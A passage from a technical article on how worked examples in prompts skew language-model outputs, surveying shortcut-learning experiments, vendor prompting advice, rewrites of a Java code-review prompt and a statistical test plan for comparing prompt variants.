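The additions had little effect by themselves; accuracy fell because the sentence was paired with a label. When the additions appeared only in the examples, the OPT models' accuracy changed by less than 5 points, and when they appeared only in the new reviews, it changed by less than 4.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Their results on film reviews support this, but on product reviews the planted sentence reduced the largest OPT model's performance least. They also planted shortcuts in a task where models had to find a film director's name or a departure date in a text. In all four comparisons, the largest OPT model's performance dropped less than the smallest's.

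A shortcut can also be a writing style, which is less artificial than a planted sentence. Accuracy fell noticeably when biblical or Shakespearean English replaced the sentence. So if all the serious bugs in a prompt's examples come from one developer who writes unusual comments, a model might treat those comments as a sign of a serious bug. Planting the sentence in one of eight examples was enough to mislead the models, and the paper reports that this did more harm than planting it in four. The Bayesian account doesn't explain this well, because four examples of a pattern should be stronger evidence than one.

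### Word overlap and three ordinary examples

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of word overlap with 3,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. The second sentence follows logically from the first in half of the pairs. The models judged whether it did, first with no examples and then with three random examples from MultiNLI. The table gives the accuracy of six of the eight models.

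| Model | No examples, second sentence follows | No examples, doesn't follow | Three examples, follows | Three examples, doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5 | 83.8 | 93.3 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 81.3 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 66.9 | 40.7 | 100.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 76.9 | 40.0 | 66.5 | 75.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 | 96.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |

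Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "yes", meaning that the second sentence followed from the first, for about 43% of all the pairs. With examples, it did so for about 77%. This raised its accuracy on the half where "yes" was right and greatly lowered it on the other half. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, the same kind of examples raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 61.7%. A team that tested the prompt only on queries like its examples would therefore have seen an improvement and kept the examples.

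Yuan and colleagues conclude that models generally do worse with examples in the prompt than without. But on these pairs, averaged over the two halves, only three of the eight models did worse with examples, while four did better and GPT-4 hardly changed.

Three random examples contain little evidence that overlap means "yes". They may have strengthened a tendency the model already had from training, or made "yes" a more likely answer, as in majority-label bias. Either way, the choice of examples mattered. With examples from the tricky collection instead of MultiNLI, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 86.3% on the pairs where the second sentence follows and 90.3% on the others, both higher than without examples. The paper describes these better-matched examples as still worse than none, but its figures support that only for the "doesn't follow" half of two related tests, where accuracy fell by 2 and 5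 points.

Asking the model to reason step by step also changed the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo then scored 77.3% on the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and 75.3% when the prompt also had worked examples. But Gemini Pro fell from 94.6% to 64.5% on the same pairs, so step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably protect against the effect.

### Easy examples for harder problems

Examples can also help with queries that look quite different from them. Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to do arithmetic with addition before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 is 20 instead of 11. The prompt always stated this rule, but the models' training favoured the usual order.

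The researchers generated five sets of 200 expressions, which differed in how deeply they nested brackets and how many operations each bracket contained. To choose examples, they had a model work through a separate set of expressions. Whenever it made a mistake, they added that expression to the prompt with a correct step-by-step solution. They did this once with expressions as hard as the test and once with much easier ones, which had only one level of brackets. These are the accuracies on a set with two levels:

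| Model | No examples | Ten random examples | Ten chosen, as hard as the test | Ten chosen, easier than the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.0 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 33.8 | 39.0 | 41.3 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 67.5 | 66.5 | 79.0 | 87.0 |

The easier examples gave the best results for all four models, although the queries lacked the simple brackets that all those examples shared. Across the four harder sets, the easier examples beat the chosen examples of matching difficulty in 15 of 16 comparisons. An easy expression may show the unusual rule more clearly because it has fewer other steps.

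The gains depended on the layout of the prompt. The table uses the layout that worked best for each pair of models without examples. When the Gemini models received the worked steps in the other layout, examples left the thinking version's accuracy about the same or lowered it. DeepSeek Reasoner ran only once on each set because of the cost.

Examples can also lower accuracy without a mismatch. On the easiest set, DeepSeek Reasoner got 95.5% right with no examples and 80.5% with ten random examples of the same difficulty. With ten chosen examples, it got 94% or 96%, depending on where the examples came from. Fioravanti and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it shows that scoring below zero-shot doesn't prove that the examples were too different from the query.

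### The same task on a different map

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, tested a task in which almost all surface features change between the examples and the query. They placed fruits at the points of a grid and listed the fruits passed on a random walk around it. The model read only this list, such as "avocado, mango, strawberry", and had to work out which fruits were neighbours. It then saw a few pairs of fruits that were two steps apart in a fixed direction, and had to make the same move from another fruit.

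Each example in the prompt was a complete exercise of this kind with the fruits in different places. The researchers used up to 32 examples, three Qwen3 base models and five grids of different shapes and sizes. Examples improved accuracy on every grid. They still helped when they all came from grids shaped differently from the query's, so the models had learned something that did not depend on the particular map.

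The models partly learned a shortcut, which was to eliminate wrong answers. In a 16-point grid, the sample pairs and the starting fruit ruled out 13 of the fruits, leaving three possible answers. The models became more likely to choose one of these three as the number of examples grew. Shuffling the query's list destroyed the information about neighbours, but the Qwen3 models still did nearly as well as before. Elimination therefore explains much of their gain, but not all of it, because the models also became better at choosing among the remaining three.

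Examples with different surroundings also helped models in a more practical test. Models were better at choosing the next click or entry on a web page when the prompt included examples from other websites.

### Whether the rule still holds

Examples seem to help when the rule they suggest also works for the query, even if the query looks different. Addition came first no matter how many brackets an expression had. Elimination was a shortcut, but it helped the models because it worked on every grid. By contrast, the link between a planted sentence and a label held in the examples but failed in the new reviews, even though those reviews looked like the examples.

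*Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Its prompts contained images with answers, and a general instruction to look at the examples and answer the last question. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, scored about 32% with no examples, 57.5% with two correct examples and 14% with two that followed the wrong rule. With four examples, it scored 66.6% when they were correct and about 16% when they followed the wrong rule. Examples with the wrong rule were therefore much worse than no examples. The harm would probably be smaller in a prompt that described the task, since here the model had only the examples to work it out from.

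The Java example in the code-review prompt could suggest either "find the most serious problem", which works for Python, Rust and YAML, or "look for a value that might be null", which often doesn't. Translating the example into Python would leave both rules possible, but adding a second example with a different fault would distinguish them, even if it was also in Java.

The experiments in this comparison used different models and tasks, and none varied the rule and the surface independently. The comparison also can't explain why random examples hurt DeepSeek Reasoner's performance on easy arithmetic, where the examples matched the query in both rule and difficulty.

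### How many examples to give

If the Bayesian account is right, a longer list of similar examples should make the skew worse. But in the planted-shortcut experiment, going from two examples to eight generally reduced the loss, though the largest OPT model's loss was greatest with four. The extra examples may have shown the models more of the real difference between positive and negative reviews.

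Too many examples can lower accuracy even when they are relevant. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort software requirements, such as "the system must respond within two seconds", into types. For each query, they chose up to 160 examples that shared distinctive words with it, and made sure to include rare types. They used two tests, PURE, which had two types of requirement, and PROMISE, which had twelve.

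| Model | PURE, two types | PROMISE, twelve types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Peaks at about 5 to 20 examples, then declines slowly | No large drop |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Peaks at about 5 to 20, then declines slowly | No large drop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Peaks at about 5 to 20, then declines slowly | Declines sharply with many examples |
| Gemma 3 4B | Peaks at about 5 to 20, then declines slowly | Declines sharply with many examples |
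| Llama 3.2 3B | Declines from the start | Declines sharply, especially beyond 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Levels off | Still gaining between 120 and 160 |
| Mistral 7B | Keeps improving | Stays steady overall |

The best number of examples varies by model. The smallest Llama model had the most trouble, and on a two-type version of PROMISE its answers became random or all of one type once the prompt had more than 20 examples. This looks more like difficulty with long prompts than skew, because the researchers chose examples that resembled the query. When they relabelled PROMISE to match a newer industry standard, all the models did best with fewer examples than before. They suggest that the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training, so the models had less to learn from the examples.

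The arithmetic experiment gave a similar range. Accuracy levelled off at about ten examples and usually declined beyond 50.

A model's score can also be lowest with only a few examples. In a classification test in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 0.91 with no examples, 0.64 with two and about 0.78 with five or eight. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because with a few examples in the prompt the model wrote longer answers in which the correct label could appear among irrelevant text. Someone who tested only zero and two examples would have overestimated the harm from a longer list, while testing only two and five would have suggested that more examples help.

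### Stronger models and reasoning models

Examples tend to raise or lower a strong model's accuracy less than a weaker model's. GPT-4 was almost unaffected by the three MultiNLI examples that misled GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's text classification by 1 to 3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10% but lost about 4% on one set of questions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that examples had minimal effects on high-performing models, except for Claude 3 Opus, whose score dropped by 6.8%. According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), worked examples rarely improve strong models' reasoning and mainly show them how to format the answer.

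These average scores come from queries that mostly resembled the examples, so they don't show that strong models ignore a misleading feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo also improved on ordinary pairs while failing on the tricky ones.

Reasoning models' reputation for doing badly with examples comes largely from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on one of the first open reasoning models. It says that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem and the output format instead. The report gives no figures with this claim, and later tests of R1 only partly agree. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning on absurd versions of real-world situations, adding examples lowered an updated R1's score from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. But a perfect score can't improve, and some ordinary models lost far more. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example,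 fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules.

*Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by contrast, found that R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The line between a four-star and a five-star review is partly a convention, which a model can learn from examples but not work out by reasoning. Logic puzzles have no such convention, which may explain the difference. This explanation also fits the arithmetic results, where examples of an unfamiliar rule raised DeepSeek Reasoner's accuracy by up to 25 points.

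There is little evidence on the models of 2026. Matsutani and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on the fruit grids, and examples helped all three substantially. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples. Shuffling the query's list hurt these models much more than it hurt the small Qwen3 models, so they relied less on elimination and more on the map. But the researchers switched reasoning off, or set it to low for Gemini, and limited each answer to 16 tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether longer reasoning would help strong models notice that an example doesn't fit the query.

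### When a model follows the prompt more closely

A model that follows instructions more closely might take "review any code" literally and ignore that the example is in Java. It might also treat the example as part of the instructions and copy every detail. Better instruction-following could therefore reduce the skew or increase it.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the second effect in school maths problems. The researchers gave three models either solved problems from the same dataset as the test or solutions the models had written themselves. The two sources covered the same kind of maths but differed in style.

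| Examples in the prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| One from the dataset | 72.2 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| Sixteen from the dataset | 72.3 | 84.5 | 79.3 |
| One in the model's own style | 81.6 | 89.5 | 75.8 |
| Sixteen in the model's own style | 83.6 | 89.6 | 72.8 |

Mathstral, a maths model, scored more than 11 points lower when the prompt included a single example from the dataset. Almost all of that loss disappeared when the examples were in the model's own style. Pushkin and colleagues argue that such a model can already reason step by step, so an unfamiliar style only interferes. Llama 3.1 gained from the dataset's examples. Without them, it sometimes gave its answer first and a justification afterwards, and the examples led it to reason before answering. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt with no examples worked at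 least as well, at 81.4%.

Qwen2.5 shows how an instruction can strengthen an example's influence. The dataset's solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. After one example, Qwen2.5 rarely copied the signs, so a scorer that looked for them gave it only 3.0%. When the researchers instead asked the model to state its final answer separately, it scored 86.9%. They then added an instruction to use the dataset's answer format. Qwen2.5 followed the format almost every time, but its accuracy fell to 83.4%, perhaps because it also adopted more of the dataset's style. The other two models showed no such loss.

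Training a model to learn more from examples can also make bad examples more harmful. Shabtay and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B on puzzles whose rule appeared only in the examples. Training raised accuracy from 66.6% to 88.6% when the prompt had four correct examples, but lowered it from about 16% to 10% when the four examples followed a different rule from the query's. The trained model was better at finding the rule in its examples, and it followed that rule even when the query needed a different one.

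## How to reduce the skew and test for it

A team whose Java example skews its reviews can delete the example, add different ones, choose one to suit each query, or state what it wants. It can also put the example inside tags or replace the example's details with placeholders. Experiments on related tasks support the first four remedies, at least in part. The evidence for tags and placeholders is mostly developers' experience. None of the experiments used a code-review prompt, so the team should test whichever remedy it picks.

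### Deleting the example and stating a rule

If you delete the example, the model has no Java to copy and no evidence that the task is limited to Java. Deleting the example would have stopped Command R from answering most English questions in the wrong language. But deletion doesn't change a model's defaults, and it also removes what the prompt's author meant to teach. Without examples, Mistral 7B probably couldn't infer what form its answers about the Ukrainian news texts should take.

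OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, from July 2026, reports that leaner standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of the company's internal tests of coding agents, and lowered costs by 33 to 67%. The advice covers repeated instructions, examples and wordy tool descriptions together, so these figures don't show how much the examples mattered. OpenAI recommends removing one group at a time and rerunning the same tests. An example should stay if it expresses a product requirement or corrects a failure that developers have measured.

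Adding a rule to the prompt can reduce an example's influence. In the earlier Bayesian illustration, adding "the code may be in any language" to a prompt with one Java example lowers the probability of "review Java code" from 36% to about 5%. Naming the language also seems to counter a model's defaults, since most of the models Moumoula and colleagues tested rarely used the wrong language when the prompt named one.

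Anthropic and OpenAI both advise developers to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. "Write the fix in the language of the code under review" follows that advice, while "do not write Java" mentions Java again. Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Adding that developers will paste the fix straight into the file means the model can infer that a Python file needs Python.

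The same approach works for tone. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 guide that labels like "friendly" are ambiguous, and suggests describing specific choices, such as acknowledging a customer's problem before giving the next step. The shop with the curt sample reply could keep the sample and add that instruction.

A rule's main weakness is that its author has to anticipate the problem. Few people would think to write "don't favour null references" before seeing a model do it. An instruction can also strengthen an example's influence, as when Qwen2.5's accuracy fell after Pushkin and colleagues told it to follow the dataset's answer format.

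### Varied examples and matching examples

Varying a feature across the examples gives the model evidence that the feature doesn't matter, and leaves no single version to copy. A single counterexample had a large effect in Liu's experiment, and mixed-language examples usually worked better than English ones for languages with little training text. But variation may not fully remove the skew, because the models that Si and colleagues tested responded only partly to clearer examples.

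Varying the examples reduces the skew only in the features that vary. Examples in Java, Python and Rust that all show a missing value would make the model less likely to infer that its task is to review Java code, but more likely to infer that its task is to find null references. The prompt's author therefore has to look for everything the examples have in common, including their length and whether they all report a fault. Layout is an exception, because the author wants the model to copy it. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends identical formatting across examples, down to the white space and line breaks.

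A program can select an example that matches each query instead of varying the examples. The model may then copy the example's language without harm. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, matching examples usually worked better than mixed ones, but the gain can be negligible, as it was when models looked for refactorings in Python.

If an example closely resembles the code under review, the model may repeat the example's verdict. It is probably safer to match only the programming language, which a program can identify from the file's extension, and let the faults differ. This requires at least one good example per language, which a team with few Rust reviews may not have. Using a new example for every query would also lose some of the discount OpenAI gives for text that repeats at the start of successive prompts. Storing one prompt per language would keep most of that discount.

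For reviews that end in a fixed label such as "risky" or "safe", contextual calibration can correct the answers afterwards, but it needs the probability of each label. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the settings that return token probabilities are unsupported, so developers can't use calibration with the models it covers.

### Tags and placeholders

Anthropic recommends wrapping each example in `<example>` tags so that Claude can distinguish it from the instructions, and OpenAI and Google recommend similar markers. None of the three gives figures for how much this helps. Tags should help most when a model mistakes an example for live data, as the financial assistant did when it took facts from its examples. They are less likely to help with a Java example, because the prompt still contains Java code that the model can copy.

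Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) describes tags as less necessary with modern models and suggests that clear headings usually work just as well, but Anthropic still recommends tags in its current guide. Tags add only a few tokens, so a team loses little by using them.

A placeholder shows the form of an answer without real content. OpenAI's help page, for example, specifies one line of an answer as `Company names: <comma_separated_list_of_company_names>`. In the Java example, placeholders would replace the class name, the address and the null reference, so none of these details could leak into other reviews. Experimental evidence supports this indirectly, since a solved Java puzzle helped GPT-4o-mini less when the puzzle's variables had meaningless names.

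That result also shows that replacing content with placeholders stops the model from learning what the content could have taught it, such as how serious a fault must be before it is worth reporting. The model might also copy a placeholder into its answer, though a program can easily detect that.

If the example is only there to show a layout, the team may not need it. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer *structured outputs*, a feature that makes responses fit a layout the developer defines. The team could define `Problem` and `Fix` this way and leave out `Class`, which made no sense for YAML.

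### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advise

In its current guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends examples that are relevant, diverse and tagged. They should cover unusual cases and vary enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns", which describes skew well. In October 2025, Anthropic recommended three to five examples and told developers that more examples meant better performance. The current advice on examples gives no number and omits that claim.

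The November 2025 post advises starting with one example and adding more only if the output falls short. It also warns that Claude 4.x models pay very close attention to the details of examples. The advice and the warning are hard to reconcile, because a single example doesn't indicate which of its details matter. Anthropic's October 2026 version of the guide adds that worked examples affect how Claude reasons before it answers. If so, a Java example could influence which faults the model considers even when the review contains no Java.

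OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few only if the output has more complex requirements. Any examples must agree closely with the instructions, because discrepancies may produce poor results. The developer Willison remarked on this advice in *OpenAI reasoning models* because providing examples was, in his words, "the single most powerful prompting tip I know". OpenAI wrote the advice for models such as o3 and o4-mini, and the page now carries the heading "Legacy APIs".

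OpenAI's advice for later models also favours short prompts and descriptions in words. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends starting with the smallest prompt that does the job, because instructions left over from older models can narrow the range of solutions a model considers. *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to information in its context. The GPT-6.2 guide, from December 2026, tells developers to describe their project's coding conventions and has no advice on worked examples.

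OpenAI's general guide, whose code samples use GPT-6 Astra, still recommends examples that show a diverse range of inputs with the desired outputs. Its sample prompt for labelling product reviews has one positive, one neutral and one negative example, a balance that should limit majority-label bias. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore agree that examples should vary, and differ mainly on whether to include any at first.

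Google's guides give conflicting advice on whether examples can replace instructions. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including examples and suggests that developers can drop the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends always pairing examples with clear instructions, because models may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. The evidence on ambiguous examples favours Google Cloud's advice. For reasoning models, Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* suggests starting with general instructions but adds that several examples can further improve accuracy. The model-specific advice in *Prompt design strategies* is for Gemini 3, so it may not suit newer models.

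An illustration in Google Cloud's guide may contain a small case of skew. The task is to extract a phone's technical specifications, and the example is meant to show that field names should be in lower case. Without the example, the model lists the network, memory, processor, storage and colour. With an example about a Wi-Fi router, the model writes the field names in lower case but also adds a `product` field, which the router's entry had. The guide doesn't mention this field as something the example was meant to teach, though the field may be useful and one output proves little.

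### Two rewrites of the Java prompt

The first rewrite keeps the original instruction and Java example, and adds three examples that differ in language, fault and verdict:

```
Review the code below. Report the most serious problem
and suggest a fix.

<examples>
<example>
File:    UserService.java
Code:    String city = user.getAddress().getCity();
Problem: getAddress() can return null, and the next call
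         then throws a NullPointerException.
Fix:     Address a = user.getAddress();
         String city = (a == null) ? "unknown" : a.getCity();
</example>
<example>
File:    build.yml
Code:    timeout-minutes: 10
Problem: None
Fix:     None
</example>
<example>
File:    jobs.py
Code:    if status is "done": archive(job)
Problem: "is" checks for the same object, so two equal
         strings can fail the test.
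Fix:     if status == "done": archive(job)
</example>
<example>
File:    clean.sh
Code:    rm -rf "$DIR/cache"
Problem: If DIR is empty, this deletes /cache.
Fix:     rm -rf "${DIR:?}/cache"
</example>
</examples>

Now review this
File:    {file name}
Code:    {code to review}
```

`File` replaces `Class` because all code in the repository has a file name. The YAML example shows that a review may find nothing wrong, which the original prompt didn't show. It isn't the last example because recency bias could then make the model answer "None" too often. Each language appears only once, so the model could still associate Python with comparison errors, and preventing that would take more examples.

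The second rewrite has a rule and no example:

```
Review the code below and report its most serious problem,
whatever kind it is. Consider the faults typical of the
code's language.
```

Answer in this form:
Problem: <one or two sentences on what goes wrong, and when>
Fix:     <corrected code, in the same language as the
         code under review>

If there is no serious problem, write "None" in both fields.

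File:    {file name}
Code:    {code to review}
```

This prompt contains no Java and no null reference, so if either appears in a Python review, it must come from the model's defaults or the code itself. The prompt is also shorter, but it leaves the model to judge what counts as serious, which the team may find easier to show with an example than to describe.

Anthropic's emphasis on examples is a reason to start with the first prompt, and OpenAI's advice for reasoning models is a reason to start with the second. The team could also combine the two, but testing them separately first would show which change made the difference.

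### A test with four prompts

To test whether the Java example is causing the skew, the team can run the same queries with four versions of the original prompt. Each version needs the same written instructions about layout, or the ones without an example may fail because the model doesn't know the format.

| What the prompt contains | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| No example | How the model performs by default |
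| The Java example | The overall effect of adding that example |
| The same example in the query's language | Whether the harm depends on the example being in Java |
| Random text as long as the example | Whether a longer prompt is enough to cause the harm |

The translated example should show the same kind of fault, so that only the language changes. In Python, a null reference becomes a `None`, and in Rust it becomes a call to `unwrap()` on a value that may be missing. YAML has no close equivalent, so the team would have to change the fault as well, and couldn't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the fault. The random text is an imperfect control, as it was in Ovcharov's experiment.

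The queries should be real pieces of code with known faults, plus some code with none. With 200 queries in each of four languages, the four prompts require 3,200 reviews. For each review, the team should record separately whether the model found the fault, wrote the fix in the right language, warned of a missing value, and followed the layout. Whoever marks the reviews shouldn't know which prompt produced them.

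A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and GPT-6.2 no longer lets developers set the temperature to reduce this variation. The team should therefore run the prompt without an example twice and count how many results differ between the two runs. If it runs every query several times, it should combine the results for each query, because five answers to one query are weaker evidence than answers to five queries. OpenAI also recommends fixing the exact version of the model, because versions within a family can behave differently.

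### One comparison worked through

Suppose the team runs 200 Python queries with no example and then with the Java example. These are invented results:

| | Right with the Java example | Wrong with the Java example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with no example | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Wrong with no example | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 114 | 86 | 200 |

The example turned 30 right answers wrong and 14 wrong answers right. Accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, a loss of 8 points.

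*McNemar's test* estimates whether chance could explain such a loss. It ignores the 156 queries with the same result both times. If the example made no overall difference, the other 44 should have split about evenly, with 22 changing in each direction. With $b$ answers that became wrong and $c$ that became right, the test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(30 - 14)^2}{44} \approx 5.8$$

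This gives a p-value of about 0.02, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if the example had no overall effect. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14 points.

McNemar's test is more sensitive than comparing only the totals because it compares the two results for each query, so differences in difficulty between queries don't add noise. A standard test that treats the totals, 130 and 114, as results from two unrelated sets of queries gives a p-value of about 0.10, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant.

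The test measures only the difference between gains and losses. If 30 answers had become wrong and 30 had become right, the result would be zero, even though the example might have changed which bugs the model finds. The team should also read the reviews that changed. If most of the 30 new errors are warnings about `None`, that suggests the null reference in the example caused them.

The other two prompts help to identify the cause. Each row of this table is a different invented outcome, in right answers out of 200:

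| No example | Java example | Python example | Random text | Likely cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 114 | 130 | 130 | The example's being in Java |
| 130 | 114 | 114 | 130 | Something that both examples share, such as the null reference |
| 130 | 114 | 114 | 114 | The longer prompt |

Real results will be less clear, and making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Comparing each of the other three prompts with the one without an example, in four languages, takes 12 tests. Even if none of the prompts had any effect, and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The team should choose its main comparison before it sees the results, or set a threshold much lower than 0.05.

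### Why a test on Java alone would miss the loss

On Java queries, the narrow task and the intended task mostly lead to the same answer. A model that reviews only Java code will still review the code in these queries, a model that copies the example's language will use the correct language, and a warning about a null reference will often be right. The example may even raise the score, as ordinary MultiNLI examples did for GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary sentence pairs.

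The test needs a separate score for each language, because an overall average can hide a loss in a less common one. Suppose an example in a code-review prompt raises accuracy by 8 points on Java and lowers it by 8 on Python, and that 80% of the test queries are in Java and 20% in Python. The average rises by 4.8 points (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 8), so a team that looked only at the average would keep the example even though it makes the Python reviews worse. The test also needs enough queries in the less common languages to detect a loss.
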